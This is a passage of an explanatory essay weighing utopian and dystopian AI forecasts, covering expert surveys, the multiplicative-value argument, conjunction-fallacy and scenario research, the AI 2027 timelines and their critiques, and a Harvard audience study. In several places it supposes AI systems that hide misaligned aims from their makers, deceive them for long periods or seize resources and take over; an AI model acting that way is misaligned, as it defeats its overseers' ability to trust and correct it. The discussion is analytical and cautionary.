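Popper's argument also counts against carrying on as usual. Building superintelligence as fast as possible would be a sweeping change whose effects nobody can foresee, and some of the people in charge hope it will compress a century of progress into a few years. That is much closer to utopian engineering than to reforming one institution at a time. A piecemeal engineer would want developers to increase AI's capabilities in small steps and pause after each one long enough to find mistakes. If companies won't pause voluntarily,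 governments may have to make them, and enforcing that worldwide could require the sort of sweeping power Popper distrusted.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that there is no single fatal step, because people can keep control throughout. They also want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. But they cautiously support releasing powerful models for anyone to download, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. Nobody can recall such a model once people have copied it, so governments could change course only on later releases. This policy is therefore safe only if the normal view is right about the models already out.

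## Whether AI's outcomes really lie at the extremes

Talk of utopia and dystopia is accurate if most of the futures AI could bring are either wonderful or terrible. If most are somewhere in between, such talk misleads people about what to expect, though it may still be right about what is at stake. Nobody can observe how possible futures are distributed, so the evidence consists of arguments about what powerful AI would do and surveys of what experts expect.

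### Why outcomes might cluster

The usual argument that outcomes cluster at the extremes has four premises:

1. People will build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
2. Those systems, or the people who control them, will gain enough power to decide how the whole world works.
3. They will be able to make their decisions permanent.
4. What they make permanent will be either very good or very bad.

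Narayanan and Kapoor reject the second premise because they expect people to keep control of AI throughout. Other critics doubt that the outcome would be permanent. Past rulers couldn't make their regimes last for ever, partly because they died and partly because they depended on soldiers who might refuse to shoot. AI systems don't grow old, and a dictator with an army of obedient ones wouldn't have to fear a mutiny. He could order them to enforce his rules after his death. This is a good reason to think AI could make a regime last much longer, but to last for ever, the regime would have to copy its aims correctly into every new generation of its AI and keep every rival from catching up.

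The last premise seems the weakest, because an outcome can be permanent without being extreme. For example, governments might sign a treaty in 2045 on how to share the proceeds of AI, with terms that nobody can ever amend. Everyone would get a comfortable flat and good healthcare, and AI systems would prevent wars. Most people alive today would be better off in that world, but their great-grandchildren might think of a much better one and never be allowed to try it.

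Defenders of the view that AI's outcomes lie at the extremes reply that a very capable system would pursue its aims thoroughly. It might take all the land and energy people need to live if its aims differed even slightly from what people want, but it would keep improving things for as long as it could if its aims were right. This reply works best for a single system with a single aim. If several governments, companies and AI systems had to bargain with each other, they might well reach a compromise that fully meets none of their aims.

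Small flaws also add up if they are permanent. A society that stays 1% worse than it could be for a million years loses as much as it would by being worthless for 10,000. That total may be called an enormous loss even though nobody who lived there would call the society a dystopia. People sometimes disagree about whether a future is extreme only because some are measuring the total loss and others are measuring what life there is like.

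Someone who gives each of the four premises a 70% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, should put the chance that all four are true at about 24%. She could then reasonably reject the claim that most futures are extreme, though the extreme ones might still deserve most of her attention.

### How an unlikely extreme can matter most

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe worth −100, an 80% chance of leading to an ordinary future worth about 0, and a 10% chance of leading to a very good one. A government can afford only one of two programmes. A safety programme would move one percentage point of probability from catastrophe to ordinary futures, which raises the expected value by 1 (1% of 100). A retraining programme for people who lose their jobs would make every ordinary future better by 1, which raises the expected value by 0.8, because the chance of an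 ordinary future is 80%.

The safety programme wins, although an ordinary future is eight times as likely as a catastrophe. But the result changes easily:

| Numbers | Gain from safety | Gain from retraining |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 | 0.8 |
| Catastrophe is worth −70 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Catastrophe is worth −1,000 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Retraining improves ordinary futures by 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Safety work moves only half a point | 0.5 | 0.8 |

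With the other numbers unchanged, the two programmes are equally good when a catastrophe is worth −80.

The 10% has almost no effect on this. If the chance of catastrophe were 3%, reducing it by one point would still gain 1. The stakes depend on how much worse a catastrophe would be than an ordinary future and how much anyone can do about it, so an unlikely extreme can still dominate them.

The same arithmetic is easy to abuse, because anyone can change the result by making up a bigger number. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of an outcome worth −1,000,000 counts as much as an outcome worth −100 that is sure to happen. Anyone who relies on such a figure should explain why the outcome would be so bad and why its chance isn't one in ten billion. The "one percentage point" is also a guess, since nobody has measured how much a safety programme reduces the risk of extinction.

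### How a pleasant future could miss most of the value

The example treats all ordinary futures as about equally good. William MacAskill, who proposed aiming for a viatopia, and his colleague Fin Moorhouse think this could be a huge mistake. In "No Easy Eutopia", part of MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), they argue that even a future most people would be glad to live in could fall far short of a "eutopia", a future close to the best achievable.

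One of their reasons is that the value of a future may be a product of several factors. For example, a society's total wellbeing is the number of people multiplied by their average wellbeing. If a society has half as many people as it could, and their lives go half as well as they could, it has a quarter of the possible wellbeing. With five such factors, a society that reaches half the possible level on each has 1/32, or about 3%, of the possible value.

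In one possible future, there is no poverty, disease or war, people are free to live as they like, and AI systems do all the work. The AI systems have feelings and most of them are miserable, but nobody has checked. People also never settle beyond the solar system, although they safely could, so trillions of good lives never happen. The people in this world may be very happy and not know that anything is missing. Prosperous Athenians, many of whom owned slaves, probably thought they lived well too.

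If value does work like this, futures don't cluster at both ends. Suppose each of the five factors is independently and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The median future would then keep about 1% of the possible value, and only about one future in 1,300 would keep even half. Nearly all futures would be near the bottom of the scale, with a few far above them.

This also changes what is worth working on. If extinction counts as 0, the pleasant world as 3 and the best possible future as 100, moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to the pleasant world gains 0.03. Moving one from the pleasant world to the best future gains 0.97, about 30 times as much. Someone who accepts these numbers should care a great deal about what kind of good future people get, not only about whether they survive.

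The 1/32 figure is open to objection because it depends on multiplying the five factors. If they were things like art, friendship and scientific knowledge, it would be more natural to add them, and a society that got half of each would keep half of the value. The number of factors is also somewhat arbitrary. With ten instead of five, the same society would seem to keep less than a thousandth of the value. The figure is best read as an illustration of how quickly losses can multiply, not as an estimate.

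The answer also depends on people's moral views. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a view "fussy" if it counts only a narrow range of futures as close to the best. Wanting as many happy lives as possible is a fussy view, because a society that stayed on one planet would miss nearly all of them. People who think a safe, free and happy Earth is about as good as things can get aren't fussy in this sense, and they have little reason to worry about the missing 97%. One reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of the essay, pointed out that people disagree about what "best" means, but suspected that humanity just hadn't thought it through carefully enough.

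It also sounds odd to say that a happy world has almost no value. Moorhouse accepts this in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. He writes that it would be a mistake to picture a future with a hundred-thousandth of the possible value as barren or hollow. Our own world might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible even without any harm or pain. A low score on his scale can therefore describe a wonderful place to live, which it would be misleading to call a dystopia.

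The most practical objection is that nobody knows how to bring about a eutopia. According to the *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his perspective. He also told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that he had "no clue" what a good society shared by humans and trillions of AI systems would look like. Someone who can't shift the percentage point in the arithmetic above achieves none of the 0.97 gain.

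MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching a eutopia to sailing to an uninhabited island. Even if the island is small, the expedition can succeed if the crew navigate well, or if a small boat can go ahead and not everyone has to land. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), they doubt that everyone will come to agree on what is best, and put more hope in a minority who care about it and bargain with the rest. For instance, people who care mostly about life on Earth might give up their claims to distant galaxies in return for more influence here. But a group could also threaten to create something horrible unless the others met its demands, and the damage from such threats could equal or outweigh the gains from trade.

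### What experts expect

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers then gave probabilities, adding up to 100%, for five long-term effects on humanity, from "extremely good" through "more or less neutral" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the last.

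The most recent published answers are from October 2023, before most of the progress that people now argue about. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but in March 2026 the creator of a Manifold betting question on the result, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), was still waiting for the figures.

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 of them took part, a response rate it puts at 15% in its *FAQ*. The median researcher gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Many researchers who leaned one way still took the opposite extreme seriously. Of the optimists, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance,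 and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least that much.

An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), is less useful here. Experts saw about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad", but that combined figure doesn't distinguish a disappointment from the end of humanity.

In 2023, AI Impacts also asked some of the researchers it surveyed directly how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience gave an average of 50.5% on almost the same question before the event began, probably in part because people who already worry about AI are more likely to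 attend an event about it.

The survey could also have attracted worried researchers, which AI Impacts tried to prevent by not mentioning risk in the invitation. It also found that researchers who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. This is good evidence against such a bias, but it also means that some of the answers were quick guesses.

The wording of the questions is a bigger worry. The same survey's forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the gap of about 70 years is hard to explain except by how people understood the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association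 of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the viewpoint of people who expect doom.

A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and reached a different conclusion. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says the results suggest that researchers are not concerned about it. The response rate was only 4%, according to AI Impacts. The two surveys may not conflict much, since the London team asked researchers what worried them most. Someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which she sees every day.

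The newest survey with a full spread of probabilities measures how big AI's effects will be, not how good. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and of "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Its members take the task fairly seriously, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In April and May 2026, the institute asked them how AI would compare with earlier technologies by 2040. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the experts' average answers:

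| AI's effect by 2040 is comparable to | Average probability |
|---|---|
| The rise of humans | 11% |
| Agriculture | 24% |
| Electricity | 35% |
| Something smaller, such as credit cards | about 30% |

The most popular level is the one that includes electricity, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as a normal technology. But the experts also gave about a one-in-three chance to an outcome at least as important as agriculture within 14 years. The superforecasters gave nearly the same answers.

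An average like this can mislead. If half the experts were sure AI's effect would be comparable to that of credit cards and the other half were sure it would be comparable to that of agriculture, the average would fall near electricity, which none of them expected. Some experts do disagree that much about extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who considers it effectively zero. On the size of AI's effects, however, many experts do choose the middle. Among those who answered both this survey and the first one in 2025, 53% thought an effect comparable to electricity was the most likely, up from 38%.

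The panel's other answers also describe futures with a good deal of both benefit and harm. Of the experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Yet in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the panel judged a major harmful event caused by AI more likely than not by 2050. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, forecasters thought rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy. That would be a large gain, but far short of Altman's world, in which AI has cured every disease.

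Some frightening survey results also concern this middle ground. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, and they gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if people carry on as usual. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. A few large hurricanes have cost that much, so an outcome can meet this definition and still fall far short of the end of civilisation.

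Researchers can want more caution without expecting an extreme outcome. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI.

The experts may also be underestimating AI. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best system would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The best system at the start of the survey could manage 1.5 hours, and another had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by the time the survey closed three weeks later. If the same experts are underestimating AI's effects on society to a similar degree, the probability of the two categories for the largest change in their 2040 forecast should be higher than 35%. Extreme change would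 then be more likely, but it could still be good or bad.

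## Whether vivid scenarios distort judgements of likelihood

If people judge how likely a future is partly by how easily they can picture it, a detailed story about extinction by AI could raise their estimates of its probability without giving them any evidence. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly with questions about elections, accidents and diseases. They can sometimes detect a distortion even when nobody knows the right answer, because some answers contradict each other.

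### Why a detailed story seems likelier

A story can't be more probable than any one of its parts. Whenever an earthquake causes a flood, there is a flood, but floods also have other causes. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they rate a flood caused by an earthquake as more probable than a flood from any cause.

Professional forecasters also judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than one part of it. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a test with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability both that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates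 (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high.

Students made the same mistake about disasters. They estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, but a 3.1% chance of a California earthquake that would cause such a flood.

Tversky and Kahneman think this happens because people find it easier to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause had already happened. A break in relations would be quite likely after an invasion of Poland, and that higher figure raises people's estimate of the chance that both events will happen. Motives have a similar effect. In another test, students read about a smuggler under police investigation and ranked the likelihood of conclusions the police might reach. 23% ranked his having killed an employee as more likely than his being a drug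 addict. The share was 50% when the possibility was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, even though this version excludes revenge, self-defence and every other reason.

*AI 2027* gives causes and motives for many of its events. For example, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running because a Chinese competitor is two months behind. This reason makes the decision more believable, but it also makes the story more specific and therefore less probable.

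Reading about Poland may have alerted some of the Istanbul forecasters to a real danger of invasion that the others never considered. If so, they learned something from the scenario. But people also contradict themselves when they see both statements. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Although the second group is part of the first, 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second.

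The error became much rarer when the researchers asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. Only 25% of students then made it, and 11% did if they had also estimated how many of the men were over 55. A reader of *AI 2027* could similarly picture 100 ways the next decade might go, count those in which AI systems take over, and then ask how many of those include a leaked memo.

Other researchers have replicated the conjunction fallacy many times since, but they still disagree about its cause. Some participants may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", and so answer a slightly different question.

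### Imagination and dread

A story might also raise people's estimates just by making them imagine an event. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in 1978 that people thought the victory they had imagined was more likely, even though they had learned nothing new about either candidate. The usual explanation is that people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, and something they have just imagined comes to mind easily.

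Imagining an outcome can make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students imagined having symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles. Others tried to imagine harder ones, such as an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Compared with students who had only read about the disease, the first group thought they were more likely to catch it and the second group thought they were less likely to.

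If this carries over to AI, we would expect people to overestimate the likelihood of robot wars, which are easy to picture, and underestimate that of good futures, which are harder to picture. The Budapest students don't fit this well, since most thought machine uprisings unlikely. A small effect is still possible, because they might have thought uprisings even less likely if they had never seen a film about one. People may also judge events a century away differently from next month's election.

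Fear could distort people's decisions even if their estimates were accurate. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked students how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. Students who faced losing $20 instead would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that strong feelings make people less sensitive to probability. If so, a person who dreads extinction might support the same policies whether the chance of it was 1% or 20%.

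Later research has weakened this conclusion. In another of the original experiments, most students preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when either was certain, but preferred the kiss when the chance of getting either was 1%. In *Many Labs 2* (2018), Klein and colleagues repeated this experiment with thousands of people and didn't find the reversal. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) explained the shock results differently, arguing that people can multiply $20 by 1% but can't easily do the same with a shock. This explanation would also apply to extinction, which has no obvious price, but the cause would be difficult arithmetic rather than fear.

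### What scenario exercises do to forecasters

The best evidence on serious scenarios comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' predictions about politics and economics for almost 20 years. Consultants were selling scenario exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence, so he tried one on some of his experts. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, he asked them whether Canada would break up. They then worked through many narrower possibilities, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony.

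Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards they added up to 158% on average. The total reached 209% among the experts whom Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Foxes were normally better forecasters than "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big idea, but in this exercise the hedgehogs did better because they dismissed odd possibilities that the foxes were open to.

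An expert can reach such a total by making only small mistakes. Suppose 20 possibilities each deserve 5%. If she finds each one a little too convincing when she thinks about it and gives it 8%, her total is 160%.

The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate. Econlib (2006) reports that the experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. Collins writes that even after the foxes adjusted their probabilities to add up to 100%, they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

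These results probably apply to AI better than those from the experiments with students, because Tetlock's participants were experts thinking about a real political question. But he asked them to give a probability for every possibility, and most readers of *AI 2027* never give one. The risk of distorted estimates is greater for a government department that discusses each of the five futures in *AI Scenarios 2030* for an afternoon and then writes down how likely each one seems.

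Scenarios can also reduce overconfidence. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, the range is usually too narrow. Paul Schoemaker (1993) found that business students gave wider ranges after working through several scenarios. In effect, he used one bias to counter another, since the stories made unlikely outcomes seem likelier to people who had been ignoring them. Somebody who is 90% sure that general AI will arrive between 2060 and 2070 could benefit from reading *AI 2027*, even if it led her to overestimate the chance of an earlier arrival.

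Training may prevent the worst of the inflation in probabilities. In a later forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped to run, some participants learned how to develop scenarios and others learned how to reason about probabilities. Those in the scenario course were taught to consider best and worst cases, make their probabilities add up to 100%, and avoid predicting too much change. Participants trained for less than an hour a year. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls this training a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their decisions.

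### Ten likely steps

Readers usually judge a long scenario one step at a time. Suppose a story about AI has ten steps, including that a company automates its research, its newest system has the wrong aims, the system hides them, and managers ignore the warnings. If each step has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, a reader might agree with every step and feel that the whole story is about 80% likely. But the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11%. At 90% per step it would be 35%, and at 70% only 3%.

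The usual reply is that one story stands for many routes to the same end. If the managers heed the warnings, a competitor with a similar system may ignore them. Suppose that whenever a step fails, there is a 50% chance that something else happens with the same effect. The chance of getting past each step is then 90%, and the chance of reaching the end is 35% instead of 11%. Or suppose that 15 mutually exclusive stories share an ending, and each has a 2% chance of happening. Together they give that ending a 30% chance.

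Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true than specific ones, but that working through a specific story is valuable even if that story is unlikely.

The reply that many routes lead to the same ending can make that ending more likely, but not details such as the year 2027 or the leaked memo. It also fails if all the routes depend on the same doubtful step. If no AI system could ever defeat humanity, then all the stories in which one does are false, however many there are.

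Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also give an estimate that is much too low. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, and put his chance at about 2%, roughly the result of multiplying six 50% chances. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages is clearly strong, so he probably has a better than even chance at the sixth. Similarly, if an AI system had already deceived its makers for a year, it would be a mistake to give it only a 50% chance of doing so for another month.

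Tversky and Kahneman pointed out a related problem that makes disasters seem too unlikely. A scenario can easily show a plan succeeding through a few likely steps. It is much less suited to showing failure, because a plan can fail in many ways, each of them unlikely. A company's plan for keeping its AI under control might read convincingly, while nobody writes a story about each of the 200 small things that could go wrong. Bostrom similarly thought that good-story bias makes people overlook dull disasters. Vivid stories can therefore make people overestimate the chance of one route to catastrophe while underestimating the overall chance.

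### The dates in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a good test of how readers interpret a detailed scenario, because its authors also published their probabilities. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, 2027 was their most likely year for general AI when the scenario came out, but Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of 2028, and Lifland had one of 2031. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less thinks 2027 is the best guess but probably wrong, and can have a median several years later.

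The story's date originally matched Kokotajlo's median, which he pushed back a year while the group was writing. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says they kept the date because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and also because "it would be annoying to change".

Several journalists took the year in the title *AI 2027* as a confident prediction. *Inc* used the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". The AI Futures Project complains that newspapers also compared the year it had previously considered most likely with its new medians, which made the change look bigger than it was. It admits that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently. This is a clear case of distortion, because readers credited the project with a claim it had never made, but the title probably contributed more to the distortion than the vivid details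 did.

The story's figures are also more exact than anyone's knowledge. In September 2027, for example, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed. Readers who see single numbers like these and skip the note beside the story miss the AI Futures Project's caveat that the progress described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. That year of the story could therefore take less than three months or as long as five years.

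A computational physicist who blogs as titotal made a more serious charge of false precision in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025). He thinks *AI 2027* spread so widely because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous, but when he examined the computer model behind its dates, he found little to support it.

He mainly criticized a curve for the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The model started at 15 minutes in 2025. In one version, which the forecasters weighted at roughly 40%, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, so the second took about 4.1 months and the third about 3.6. Infinitely many of these periods add up to only 45 months, so on this curve AI systems can do tasks of unlimited length in less than four years, whatever the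 starting length. One reader changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman programmer.

The curve could still be a fair approximation over a short period, and the forecasters switched to another method once AI systems reached a certain level. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* replies that titotal goes too far in places by demanding that every graph match past data very closely. But Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, which was one reason his median moved from 2031 to 2033 that July.

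The authors' medians for general AI continued to move back for several months:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had become only slightly earlier.

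In November, the group changed its mind much more sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028. These forecasts are close to the dates in the original story.

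Their main reason was a study by the evaluation group METR, which spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself was now responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives roughly the figure Lifland and colleagues use, that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. They calculate that this is five months ahead of the story. If AI's share were 40%, the figure would be about 1.4.

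This counts against dismissing a scenario because it is dramatic, though it doesn't vindicate readers who were sure of 2027 in 2025, since the authors themselves had good reasons for doubt at the time. It also counts against the idea that people who write vivid stories come to overestimate what they describe. Kokotajlo had spent years imagining AI systems that speed up AI research, but in August 2026 the version of the model with his assumptions put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November at less than 4%. The other authors' versions put it even lower. If METR is right, their ranges were too narrow and their estimates too low.

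Other people have also moved their dates closer since METR's report, though many remain sceptical, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, records.

### An evening at Harvard

The most direct test of whether a warning about AI changes people's estimates took place at a book event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterwards. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded.

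About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the two sets of answers for 89 of them. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, they report that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, and the researchers counted each range as its midpoint, so a median just above 50% wasn't possible. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range.

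People who knew less about the subject moved more. This table leaves out the one person who had never heard of it:

| Knowledge of the subject beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

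There were only ten experts, so the last row amounts to two people who lowered their estimates. The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among those who had known only a little.

Worried people were probably more likely to attend, which doesn't explain why the estimates rose. But people who go to such a talk may also be easier to persuade than people who don't. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the average change for the whole audience was smaller than the study suggests.

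The study also had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the six-point rise came from the arguments. Some people will change their answer if asked the same question twice in an hour, and some may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares, even in an anonymous poll. A second audience could have answered both surveys with an unrelated talk in between.

Soares has a large stake in the result because he co-wrote both the book and the study and gave the talk. Kestin, the other author, moderated the conversation. They published their questions, their figures and a long list of limitations, so there is no reason to suspect them of hiding anything. But it would be better if someone with no stake in the result repeated the study.

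Even if the event caused the rise, the audience could have learned something or been misled. Kestin and Soares favour learning, because people who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident. This is weak evidence, since someone misled by a skilful speaker would also feel more confident. The pattern in the table is consistent with both explanations, since newcomers may have changed their estimates most because the arguments were new to them, or because they didn't yet know the objections.

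Before the event, people who had heard a great deal about the subject gave roughly the same estimates as people who had heard a little. If people learned from these arguments and kept what they learned, those who had heard them many times should have arrived with higher estimates. Perhaps the effect of hearing them fades after a few weeks, or perhaps these people had since heard good replies. Or perhaps the newcomers who came were already worried.

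Soares and Kestin also spent most of the evening on arguments, so it didn't test the effect of vivid stories on their own. To separate the two effects, researchers could give one group the arguments alone and another group the same arguments inside a story like *AI 2027*. They could then ask both groups again three months later, after half of each had heard an equally good speaker on the other side.

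## Whether pictures of catastrophe move people to act

Someone who leaves a talk like Soares's with a higher estimate of the danger may still do nothing about it. She might worry more, share a video, tell a pollster that governments should regulate AI, or spend every Saturday for a year campaigning. These responses take very different amounts of effort, and researchers mostly measure the ones that take little. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 96% of respondents agreed after the Harvard event that existential risk from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares measured beliefs, so their results don't show whether anyone acted on them.

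Most of the evidence on fear and action comes from health campaigns, and some of the best comes from research on climate change. How far this evidence applies to AI depends largely on whether people think they can do anything about AI.

### Why fear needs a remedy

A fear appeal, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, is a message that presents a threat to change what people think or do. Psychologists have long disagreed about how frightening these messages should be. Some thought more fear always motivates people more, while others thought that people who are too frightened stop reading, avoid similar messages or decide that the author is exaggerating.

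According to the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992, whether a frightening message moves people to act against a threat depends on whether they believe a remedy would work. They first consider whether the threat is serious and could happen to them. If they think it is and could, they become afraid and consider whether anything would help. People who think something would help try to reduce the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated. People who think nothing would help try to reduce their fear instead, for instance by changing the channel. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* calls these two processes danger control and fear control.

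Efficacy is the belief that an action would work (response efficacy) and that one can take it (self-efficacy). A person can hold one of these beliefs without the other. For example, a smoker may be sure that quitting would save her life and equally sure that she can't quit.

A reader of *AI 2027* has a harder problem than the smoker. She may think a treaty between the United States and China would prevent the catastrophe, but she can't sign one. She can write to her representative, but may doubt that one more letter matters. Whether she writes probably depends on her participative efficacy, the belief that ordinary people's contributions matter. Many health campaigns can ignore this belief. A tetanus vaccine, for example, protects the person who gets it regardless of what other people do.

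### What the health experiments found

Frightening messages work, on average. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people, in studies that compared a frightening message with a milder one or none. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour together was 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who received the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

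Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had a larger effect if they included a statement about efficacy, depicted the threat as severe and likely to affect the reader, or recommended doing something once rather than repeatedly. The effect was also larger if more of the audience were women. They found no situation in which fear appeals reliably backfired, even without a statement about efficacy. They also did not find that very frightening messages worked less well than moderately frightening ones.

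Results varied widely between experiments. In one by Smalec and Klingle on bulimia, a frightening message had an effect of −0.60 when it gave people little reason to think they could help and 1.40 when it gave them more, though each figure came from only 22 people. In an experiment on tetanus by Ordoñana and colleagues, the effect was almost the same with a statement about efficacy (0.52) as without one (0.59).

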